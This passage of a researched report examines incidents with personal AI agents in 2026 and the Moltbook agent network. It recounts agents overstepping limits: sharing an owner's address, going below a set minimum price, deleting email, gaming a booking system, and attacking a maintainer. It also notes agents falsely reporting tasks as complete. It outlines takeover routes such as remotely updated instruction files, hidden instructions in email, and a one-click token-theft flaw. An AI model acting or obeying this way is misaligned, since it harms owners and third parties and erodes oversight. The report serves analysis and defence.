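Robb had chosen a permission called "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian summary of an Associated Press report. This let Muse act without asking him, and it used his address, which was already on the profile as the pickup location. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or giving out personal details. In another negotiation, Muse offered a price 100 dollars below the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged as an error.

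Muse broke an explicit limit when it went below the minimum price. Sharing the address was different, because a literal reading of "always allow" permits it, and the problem was that the setting covered more than Robb thought he had agreed to. A person who clicks "always allow" to avoid interruptions about a keyboard probably isn't thinking about their home address. Muse asks before important actions by default, so the setting removed the safeguard that makes hosted agents more cautious than OpenClaw.

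This is the best confirmed of the four shorter cases, because the buyer independently described the same evening and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Robb does make a living from videos about technology, which gave him a reason to tell a good story. He afterwards sharply reduced the agent's access to his apps, but Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, said in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. TechRadar also mentions an allegation from the week before that Muse had read a writer's private texts without permission.

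### Causes

The cases can be sorted by what went wrong, although most had more than one cause.

| Main cause | Case | What the owner asked for | Access that made it possible | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | Yue, February 2026 | Suggestions for tidying an inbox, with no action before approval | Deleting email | The owner |
| Over-broad permission | Boyd, January to February 2026 | A daily news summary by email | Sending texts through iMessage | The owner |
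| Over-broad permission | Robb, September 2026 | Help with selling on Marketplace | "Always allow" on his profile, which held his address | The owner and the buyer |
| Goal pursued past its limits | Bird, April 2026 | A gym class, then a better place in the queue | Requests to a booking system that did not check them | The owner |
| Hostile configuration | MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Bug fixes for scientific software | Its own GitHub account and blog, with orders not to ask | The target, then the owner |

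Rathbun's file was boastful and combative but contained no instruction to harm anyone, so "hostile" is a strong word for it. "Configuration" is also misleading if the agent wrote much of the file itself. The owner's order to respond without asking may have mattered as much as anything in the file.

The causes need different remedies. A technical block on deleting email would have protected Yue whatever the summary left out, and Boyd and Robb could have granted less access. Neither remedy would have helped much in the gym case, because the agent needed to make bookings and the booking system let it do more than that. Preventing that kind of harm depends on the model's judgement and on the security of every website the agent visits. In Rathbun's case, the owner protected their own data well but let the agent act freely on everyone else, so the person who needed protection could not restrict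 the agent.

None of these owners used a jailbreak, and no outsider is reported to have planted instructions in what the agents read. Bird and Robb asked for the sort of errand that companies advertise. Every owner could also stop the agent, though Yue had to reach the machine first, but they were too late to prevent the harm. Bird and Robb found out because their agents told them. Owners can't always rely on this, since Shapira and colleagues' agents sometimes reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

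### Why the cases don't give a rate

Five cases are weak evidence of how often agents act against their owners' wishes. To estimate p, the chance that an agent goes wrong in a year, researchers would need a sample of agents selected before anyone knew how they had behaved. People shared these cases because they were strange. An agent that archives the wrong emails or pays slightly too much for a flight doesn't make the news, so the record probably understates small harms. It also omits agents that ran for months without trouble.

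The owners aren't typical either. Yue works on AI safety, Bird leads an AI team, Boyd writes software and Robb reviews gadgets. They knew enough to work out what had happened and had an audience to tell. Less experienced owners might make more mistakes with permissions, or they might connect fewer accounts, and these cases can't show which.

The known cases are also skewed toward those that owners noticed. Yue saw the deletions as they happened, and Boyd was receiving the texts himself. When an agent harms someone else, its owner may have no reason to look, and the person harmed may not know that an agent was responsible. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list has never been found, and IBTimes UK saw no sign that anyone told them why they had lost it. Shambaugh could more easily tell that an agent was responsible, because the account had identified itself as an OpenClaw agent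 and he already knew how such agents worked.

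## What happens when individually run agents meet online?

The MJ Rathbun agent may have picked up some of its combativeness on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The site opened on 28 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, and works much like Reddit. Members post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and vote on them, and the votes add up to a score called karma. People can watch but are not supposed to take part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as the largest agent-only society open to the public, so it offers the most evidence of how individually run agents behave together.

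### How an agent joins and comes back

Willison (2026) described the procedure in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after Moltbook opened. The *Moltbook* page on ClawHub, the registry where people share OpenClaw skills, reproduces the instruction file.

1. The owner sends the agent a link to a text file on Moltbook's website and tells it to follow the instructions.
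2. The agent downloads the file, along with others that cover regular visits and messaging, and registers a name. The site returns an API key, which works as the agent's password.
3. The agent sends its owner a link, and the owner posts a message on X to show that the agent is theirs.
4. The agent adds an entry to its heartbeat checklist. If four hours have passed since its last visit, it should fetch Moltbook's latest instructions and follow them.
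5. On each visit, the agent works through those instructions, reading new posts and perhaps commenting, voting or posting.

The owner only has to send one link and post one message. After that, the heartbeat brings the agent back whether or not the owner checks on it. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that members also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents. An agent may therefore read strangers' posts while it has access to its owner's email and files.

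### One address for thousands of agents

The riskiest part of this design is the heartbeat entry. The owner accepts the instructions once, but the agent fetches a fresh copy on every visit, so whoever controls the address can later change what the agent does. Willison warned that agents would be at risk if the site's owner became malicious or someone hacked the site. ClawHub's security scan marks the skill as suspicious, largely for the same reason, and recommends asking the publisher for a fixed version.

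If agents' visits were spread evenly over the four-hour interval, half of them would fetch a malicious file within two hours and the rest within four. On 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes, so half would fetch it within 15 minutes. Keeping the control panel private would not help an owner, because the agent fetches the file itself. What each agent then did with the file would depend on its model and permissions. Hypothetically, if 100,000 agents fetched the file and one in ten obeyed it, the attacker could use 10,000 agents. OpenClaw's default settings let an agent run commands without approval.

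Nobody has reported such an attack, but Moltbook changed its own files several times, and those changes give some idea of how much control the files had. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the files and measured activity on the site before and after six changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the instructions | Activity before and after |
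|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on a new agent's first day | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
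| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, including a rule against posting just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice but carry out explicit steps in the checklist. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Moltbook's server rejects posts that exceed its rate limits, so posting could have dropped after a new limit even if agents ignored the text. The week before the cryptocurrency rule included a huge burst of token spam, and the share of such posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Every agent received the same file, so there was no comparison group. The March change is the best evidence that the wording mattered, but posting was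 already unusually high before it, and the researchers had only four days of data afterwards.

The site's founder, Matt Schlicht, also left much of its management to his own agent. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, citing NBC, reports that his bot welcomed members, made announcements, deleted spam and banned users, and that Schlicht said he did none of this himself. Nobody has reported whether the bot could edit the instruction files. If it could, thousands of agents were taking instructions from files that another loosely supervised agent could change.

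### The open database

Schlicht said that AI had written all of Moltbook's code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes finding a database key in the site's public code within minutes. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules limiting who can see what, but Moltbook's database had none. Anyone could read 1.5 million agents' API keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained keys to the owners' OpenAI accounts. An outsider could also use an agent's Moltbook key to post as that agent.

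Outsiders could also edit any post, which Wiz proved by rewriting one. The company first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. A fix at 23:29 protected the agents' keys, but anyone could still change posts until 00:44 on 1 February. Before that, one database setting let strangers put text, including hidden instructions, in front of thousands of agents. Wiz did not report being able to change the heartbeat file. Changing that file would have been more dangerous because agents were already instructed to follow it.

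The database also showed that the membership figure meant little. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how fast an account could register agents or check that an "agent" was a program. Gal Nagli, who led the research at Wiz, said on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If those accounts were still in the total, he had registered a third of it, and the other owners averaged about 59 agents each.

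Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that there were no bot farms, because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had more than one. But they counted agents that someone had claimed through X, and Moltbook's rule was one agent per X account. Wiz counted every registration. The X accounts may not belong to different people either. Nearly 99 per cent had the default profile picture and the median account had no followers, which might be expected if some people had opened accounts in bulk.

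The site Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents when Meta bought it in March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports only about 185,000 active ones, roughly 7 per cent of the total. People directed an unknown share of these agents' posts.

### What the agents wrote

Besides the studies by De Marzo and colleagues and Zerhoudi and colleagues, two others collected posts on a large scale. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public data sets from the first month.

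| Study | Period | Agents | Posts | Comments | Posts with a comment | Replies returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 94.6% | 19.7% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | 34.4% | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | 40.4% | 3.3% |

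The last column gives reciprocity, the share of reply links in which each agent replied to the other at some point. Holtz cites rates of 30 to 70 per cent on some human networks. Reciprocity on Moltbook was highest in the first few days, when the site was small.

Early on, agents wrote mostly about themselves. Holtz found language about identity in 68.1 per cent of distinct messages, and the phrase "my human" in about 9 per cent of all messages. A third of messages were exact copies of others. Later, cryptocurrency posts filled much of the site. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2 per cent of all posts in the first month were lines of code for minting or trading a token called mbc-20.

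Attention was concentrated on a small share of agents and posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 1 per cent of agents received 43.5 per cent of upvotes, while more than half of posts received none. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a separate analysis in which the top tenth of posts took 96.64 per cent of upvotes. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had posted four times. The open database had also made it possible to tamper with votes and scores, so the early figures may not reflect what agents did at all. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity followed much the same statistical patterns as in human communities. This is weak evidence of social life because, as Holtz notes, similar patterns appear in many non-social networks.

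The conversations were short. In 85.6 per cent of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads. Their crawler missed some nested replies, so the threads were probably somewhat deeper, but Holtz also found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

Many of the busiest accounts don't behave like personal agents that wake at regular intervals. One performed 58,995 actions in 40 days, usually a small fraction of a second apart. The published limits of one post every 30 minutes and 100 comments a day would have allowed about 5,900. The account looks like a script that got around the limits, and accounts like it affect every average for the site.

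There is little sign that agents learned from each other. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier, almost 65 per cent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and longer exchanges tended to repeat earlier content. Holtz found that agents copied popular messages word for word rather than adapting them. Some posts were useful, though, such as one Willison praised in which an agent explained how it controlled its owner's Android phone. An agent could save such a tip in its memory files without replying, and the studies of public posts would miss it.

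Nearly half of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected led to OpenClaw's skill registry. They treat these links as the platform linking to itself, and most of them look like comment spam. But an agent that followed such a link and installed the skill would run a stranger's code.

The same researchers classified 2.49 million posts and comments by how harmful they were. Two experts labelled 44,376 posts, and software labelled the rest by their similarity to those. They rated 3.1 per cent as toxic, 17.3 per cent as manipulative and 7.2 per cent as malicious, a label that covers scams and privacy leaks. Ten accounts produced a fifth of this material. The manipulative category includes anti-human rhetoric, so it probably contains a good deal of science-fiction role play. Scams are the more practical worry for an agent that can spend its owner's money. Almost half of the items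 about economics were rated malicious.

### Do norms form, and do rewards change behaviour?

Feng and colleagues report that agents developed norms, enforced them and drifted from their stated personalities after receiving upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured different things and found that communities had no focus, votes had no meaning and there was no enforcement.

| | Feng and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
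|---|---|---|
| Communities examined | 189 with at least 100 posts | 863 with at least 10 posts |
| What they looked for | Recurring kinds of post, which a language model judged from samples | How many topics each community mixed |
| Result | 68.8% had at least one clear pattern | 92.5% mixed nearly all topics, and 12 communities kept a clear focus |
| Enforcement | 305 of 886 posts discussing token spam complained about it | Downvotes equalled 0.6% of upvotes |
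| Upvotes | 71.0% of 9,214 agents kept less to their profile after their most popular post | Upvotes had almost no relation to a post's length or links |

Both results on norms can be true, because a community full of nearly identical token posts has a clear pattern but no discussion. Feng and colleagues counted some groups of token posts as norms. Their evidence of enforcement is 305 complaints from agents for about 597,000 token posts, or roughly one for every 2,000. There is no sign that the complaints reduced the spam.

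The finding about rewards may have a simpler explanation, because agents drifted from their profiles over time anyway. Among those active for at least a week, the average similarity between profile and output fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. An agent's posts could therefore differ after its most popular one simply because time had passed, and many agents may have joined the token craze in between. Comparing upvoted agents with agents of the same age that received no upvotes would separate the two explanations. An upvote can also affect an agent only if the agent sees it, and Moltbook's checklist did not tell agents to check on their own posts until about 1 March.

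### Coordination without cooperation

Agents on Moltbook shared a channel and a weakness, but none of these studies found lasting joint action. Agents that worked together for weeks would probably have replied to each other repeatedly, and very few agents did. The large studies used public data, so they don't cover the 4,060 private conversations that Wiz found.

"Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion, may be an example of a joint project. An owner said that his agent had invented it overnight and built it a website. Afisha Daily reports that the site claimed 64 "prophets", each able to add lines to its scripture. Even if agents wrote all of the scripture, it was a shared document with no further aim. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found posts describing cyberattacks, including designs for several agents attacking together, but these posts are not evidence that any attack happened.

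Large numbers of agents can act alike without cooperating. These agents ran the same kind of software, fetched the same checklist and copied the same messages. Someone who wanted to use them together could have reached them all by controlling the checklist, without persuading them to form a group. For loosely supervised agents, that seems a more immediate danger than a conspiracy among them.

### After the first weeks

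Many agents had stopped posting before Moltbook changed hands. Of 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7 per cent had not posted or commented for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues finished collecting data on 9 March. Some may have kept visiting without writing, especially after the new checklist discouraged needless posts. Others must have stopped because their owners turned them off, removed the skill or ran out of credit with a model provider. An agent whose owner had merely forgotten it would have kept visiting as long as its account worked.

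Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division, according to TechRadar. At the time, Moltbook claimed around 2 million posts. The October version of the study by De Marzo and colleagues covers more than 4 million, so posting evidently continued after the sale.

By late November, OpenClaw no longer read the checklist file that Moltbook's instructions had added an entry to. Agents on the newer software would need something else to prompt them to return to Moltbook, such as a scheduled job.

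At least one alternative to Moltbook has appeared. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) reported in October on The Collectives, a site with message boards for agents that its makers presented as an improvement. The report is a machine-written summary and gives no membership figures.

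## How can one tell an autonomous agent from a person directing it?

Some of the Moltbook posts that made headlines in early 2026, about conscious machines or the end of humanity, may have come from agents acting alone, and others from people directing them. Counting staged episodes as rogue behaviour would make personal agents look more dangerous than they are. But people can also use human influence as an excuse to ignore real failures, since every personal agent has an owner who set it up and some influence can always be found. An owner can also blame the agent for something the owner ordered.

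*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, argues that the central problem in investigating such agents is separating what the agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended, and that this is difficult with current methods. Shambaugh had the same difficulty with MJ Rathbun, and could put the chance that the agent acted on its own no higher than 75 per cent.

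### From puppet to independent agent

A person can direct an agent closely, loosely or hardly at all.

| Arrangement | Who chose the subject | Who wrote the words | Who chose the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types as the agent | The person | The person | The person |
| A person prompts each post | The person | The model | The person |
| A person screens the agent's drafts | Usually the model | The model | The person |
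| A person configures the agent and leaves it | The person in outline, the model in detail | The model | A timer |
| The agent acts unprompted | The model | The model | A timer or an outside event |

The same account can move between these arrangements within a day. An agent might work alone on Moltbook all morning, and its owner might use its key to publish their own words in the afternoon.

Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, became famous in 2024 for promoting a cryptocurrency. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, reportedly screened its posts by reading drafts and deciding which to publish. If so, its stranger posts show what the model could write, but not what it would have published unsupervised.

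Most Moltbook agents probably had owners who configured them and then left them to run on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the files an owner writes determine an agent's beliefs, tone and subjects, so the agent is "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". That is a fair description of a new agent, but it fits less well after a few weeks, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files and the owner may not have written the lines that shape the agent's behavior.

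Agents that act entirely unprompted seem to be less common. The laboratory agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely took initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions. Claims that an agent began an elaborate project by itself therefore need good evidence, at least for models from early 2026.

Researchers can also question owners and their agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked Moltbook owners to describe the last few times their agents had posted and to say whether they had changed how they guided the agents. It also included questions for the agents, such as what they had decided on their own. Owners can misremember or flatter themselves, and an agent's answer is generated text rather than a record of what happened.

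### Timing as a fingerprint

The best-known attempt to measure human direction is *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which measured how evenly each agent posted. An agent running on its heartbeat timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person should post less regularly. The paper used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean.

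Suppose an agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Another agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.5, 26 and 1 hours. The mean is 7.34 hours and the standard deviation is about 9.9, so the coefficient is about 1.35. (Using the sample standard deviation gives 1.5.) Dividing by the mean lets researchers compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

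Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents up to 10 February. The calculation used only posts, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and excluded gaps of less than a second between posts. It covered the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

| Coefficient of variation | Agents | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
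| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Of the 18 per cent of agents that had posted enough to classify, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and 29.9 per cent were unclear. The method therefore identified only about 3 per cent of all agents as autonomous and 10 per cent as human-influenced.

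People have often misread these figures. Complex reported that many humans were writing in the character of their agents, but irregular timing can't show who wrote a post and suggests at most that someone prompted the agent to write it. The 54 per cent that Shambaugh cited, also from this study, is a share of the agents that could be classified, not of activity on Moltbook.

### Automatic agents that look human

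In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) gives several reasons an agent might post irregularly without any help from a person. Another account may mention the agent and wake it early, the website may make it wait and retry, its owner's laptop may shut down, or the account with the model provider may run out of credit. An agent may also visit Moltbook on schedule and decide not to post. Lewis concludes that regular posting can settle whether an agent is acting on its own, while irregular posting is "only evidential".

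Skipped visits raise the coefficient considerably. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits, its coefficient is about 0.71, which Li would class as unclear. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. Because Moltbook's instructions left posting optional on each visit, many agents that nobody was prompting must have posted less often than that.

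Two events during the study could also have made regular agents look irregular, a shutdown of about 44 hours after Moltbook's security breach and the switch to half-hourly visits on 5 February. In describing the method, Li mentions removing gaps under a second but not the gap from the shutdown. Each invented agent below runs entirely on a timer.

| Agent | Coefficient of variation | Li's category |
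|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts on a random half of its four-hour visits | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts every four hours, with one 44-hour gap among 20 | 1.45 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for 10 gaps, then every half hour for 40 | 1.17 | Human-influenced |

This may explain why Li found a much higher share of autonomous agents over a few days (47.9 per cent for 3 to 6 February and 39.3 per cent for 7 to 10 February) than over the whole fortnight (15.3 per cent). Li's explanation is that a longer window reveals irregularity that a shorter one hides, but some of that irregularity could come from the shutdown and the new schedule rather than from owners.

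Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar measure to the 100 most active agents that were still running in March. They classified 99 as irregular, although most acted every few minutes or faster and a quarter of all gaps between actions were under a second, a pace at which no person works. Their result isn't directly comparable, because they combined posts with comments and counted anything above 0.7 as irregular, but it shows that software can produce very uneven timing when it works in bursts.

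Regular timing is better evidence, but it proves only that nobody prompted each post. An owner can set up an agent to advertise a cryptocurrency every four hours. One group of posts about minting a token called CLAW came mostly from "autonomous" accounts. Those agents may have needed no prompting because their owners had already told them exactly what to do.

### Checks against content and ownership

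If irregular timing indicates human direction, it should occur alongside other signs of it, such as advertising or throwaway owner accounts. Li reported this pattern in the first version of the paper, dated 7 February. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3 per cent among the most regular agents to 28.5 per cent among the least regular. Promotional and scripted-sounding content also became more common. Li argued there that a timing measure that picked up only random variation would show no relationship with content or ownership.

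Five days later, with more agents and a stricter minimum number of posts, both relationships had disappeared. Timing's association with both content and ownership was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, and neither result was statistically significant. Li now interpreted this as a sign that the three measures capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements or prompt a thoughtful essay on impulse. But by the first version's standard, the missing relationships are evidence that the timing measure is mostly noise.

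The headline figures also changed between versions. The first version classified 26.5 per cent of 7,807 agents as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. The obvious way to check the method would be to test it on posts of known origin, but the paper acknowledges that it has none. It also warns that errors may remain, because the author collected the data and wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools.

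### The shutdown as a test

Without the other checks, Li relied mainly on the shutdown. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login token by the time it came back on 3 February, so owners had to log in again by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first, as one would expect if irregular timing is a sign of human involvement.

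This conclusion has several problems. Every agent needed a person to log it in, so an early return shows that its owner was paying attention but not that the owner was choosing its posts. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown would also have one very long gap, which alone could make it count as irregular. The comparison figure of 36.9 per cent seems to be left over from the first version of the paper. In the later version, 54.8 per cent of agents were irregular, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

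The same paper reports the opposite pattern elsewhere. The autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent around the shutdown to 47.9 per cent just after it. Li attributes the rise to agents that needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their owners came back. The paper uses both results to support the timing method, but the shutdown can't test the method if either human-directed or autonomous agents returning first would support it.

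Even the length of the shutdown is unclear. The start and end times in the paper's methods section are about 68 hours apart. A 44-hour shutdown would have started a day later, on 1 February. In both cases there should have been no activity on 2 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a burst of activity around 1 and 2 February, and Lewis quotes a post dated 2 February. Either Moltbook was partly working or the dates in one of the data sets are wrong.

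### Where the viral themes came from

Li also traced six themes that had drawn attention to Moltbook. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest match, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Share of posts before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably human |
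| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Could not be classified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because only 15 per cent of classifiable agents were clearly autonomous. Four themes had a classifiable first author. If those authors had been picked at random from the classifiable agents, there would be a roughly even chance that none was clearly autonomous.

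The paper also counted a theme as probably human if its share fell by more than half after the restart, on the reasoning that people had stopped promoting it. But themes lose popularity on any website. The paper attributes an almost fourfold fall in the phrase "my human" to a break in Moltbook's automated suggestions, so even by its own account a theme can collapse for reasons unrelated to people prompting their agents.

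The consciousness theme shows how uncertain these origins are. Its keywords included words as general as "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered the post sophisticated enough to suggest careful human composition, although current language models write such posts easily. It probably came from an agent called Dominus, since Lewis cites a post by that account titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. No person could have typed that fast, so the account was running on software, at least for its comments. Its owner may still have suggested the subject of the post.

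### Speed, coordination and puzzles

Lewis uses such speeds to identify accounts that people could not have been operating by hand. The clearest example is eudaemon_0, which published 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of those comments, each about 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. When another agent falsely claimed that eudaemon_0 had merged with it, eudaemon_0 posted a denial six minutes later. An agent that responds to events in this way will post at irregular times even if nobody is prompting it.

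But speed shows only that a person didn't type the comments as they were posted. A person can have a program prepare a hundred comments on a chosen subject and publish them all at once. In Li's strongest case of human direction, four accounts produced 32 per cent of all the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which might point to several operators. Either way, these accounts were among the most mechanical on the site and were probably also following a person's plan.

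People can also start a trend that agents then spread. The Decoder describes researchers who got around Moltbook's limit of one agent per person, published posts from templates and arranged upvotes for them. Other agents soon began to post their own variations, possibly without prompting from anyone.

Moltbook tried to keep people out with puzzles meant to be easy for a model and hard for a person. According to Lewis, the site briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing one. An owner can also pass by having the agent solve the puzzle and then telling it what to write, so passing shows only that a model was available.

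Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. His findings cast doubt on those posts, and the open database casts doubt on any post from before Moltbook closed it, but neither shows how many of the other posts came from people. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

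Nobody appears to have repeated the timing study with agents whose prompting was known. Later researchers have mostly proceeded without answering the question. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, notes that the volume of posting is consistent with heavy automation, but acknowledges that it did not check whether the accounts were non-human. Researchers could test the method directly and fairly cheaply by running 200 agents, prompting half by hand, leaving the rest on a timer and seeing how many the coefficient sorted correctly.

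### Records that would settle a case

The public can see only an agent's output. The evidence about who directed it is in records that the owner, the model provider and the website hold separately.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Whether an owner's message, a heartbeat or someone else's post came just before the action | The owner |
| Past versions of the personality and memory files | Who wrote each instruction, and when | The owner, if the software saves them |
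| Provider's log of model calls | The text the model received and what it returned | The model provider |
| Website's access log | Which key and internet address each post came from | The website |

If the MJ Rathbun agent's transcript showed a heartbeat just before it wrote the attack on Shambaugh, with no message from its owner since Shambaugh had rejected its code, that would be strong evidence that it acted unprompted. Dated copies of its personality file would then show how much the owner's instructions had contributed. If the transcript contained no sign of the post, someone had probably published it by other means.

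An owner can edit a transcript before showing it to anyone, but a signed action log makes this harder. For each action, the software records the time, what triggered it and what the agent did. It adds a fingerprint of the previous entry (a short code calculated from that entry's contents) and signs the result with a secret key. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

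On a self-hosted agent, however, the owner controls the machine and probably the key, and could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. Sending each fingerprint to an outside service as it is created would expose this, because the rewritten log would not match the copies. The owner could still deceive the software, for example by sending instructions from a second account so that they looked like a stranger's message. The provider's and website's logs could help expose that, but only if investigators obtained them before they were deleted. With a hosted agent, the company keeps the log, so the user can't alter it, but outsiders have to trust the company's copy.

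## How do outsiders take over personal agents?

An agent's records may show that an outsider, rather than its owner or its model, chose its actions. An outsider can take over an agent through a control panel open to the internet, a flaw in the software, a malicious skill, or instructions hidden in something the agent reads. Thieves can also copy the agent's stored keys and use its owner's accounts directly. Criminals have published many malicious skills and stolen at least one owner's agent files. Most of the evidence about the other routes comes from researchers' tests.

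### Three permissions that are dangerous together

An agent is easiest to exploit when it has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can act on the outside world. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise new email each morning, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward any password-reset messages to a stranger. The agent reads the instruction because anyone can email its owner, and it can obey because it can search the inbox and send email.

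Removing any one of the three would prevent this theft. An agent with only an empty test inbox has nothing to steal, one that never reads strangers' messages doesn't receive the instruction, and one that can't send anything can't pass on what it finds. Other harm would still be possible. For example, an agent that can't send messages might delete files.

Owners usually grant these permissions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and may never consider them together. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security company, notes that organisations have traditionally secured such systems separately, but one assistant can reach them all. By default, OpenClaw already lets the agent read files, run commands and send messages anywhere. Connecting an inbox or asking the agent to browse the web also exposes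 it to material from strangers.

### An open control panel

Anyone who gets into an agent's control panel can give it orders as its owner would, change its settings and often read its keys. Owners usually expose the panel themselves to get remote access, and tens of thousands had done so by early February. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that found hundreds of panels leaking complete configuration files, including keys to model accounts and tokens for chat apps. The leaks don't show how many thieves took this data. An encrypted tunnel, which the security news site CyberInsider recommends, is a safer way to get remote access.

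### The one-click flaw

A flaw in OpenClaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2026-25253, could let a stranger take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw's panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, and sent the owner's access token to that address without asking. A stranger with the token could loosen the rules on the agent's tools and run commands on the owner's computer. Keeping the panel private was not enough to protect owners, because their own browsers made the connection. The attack worked even on agents that accepted connections only from their own machine. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

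In depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, the researcher who found the flaw demonstrated the whole attack. An attacker's access depended on what the owner had connected, and could include text messages and the keys to a payment account.

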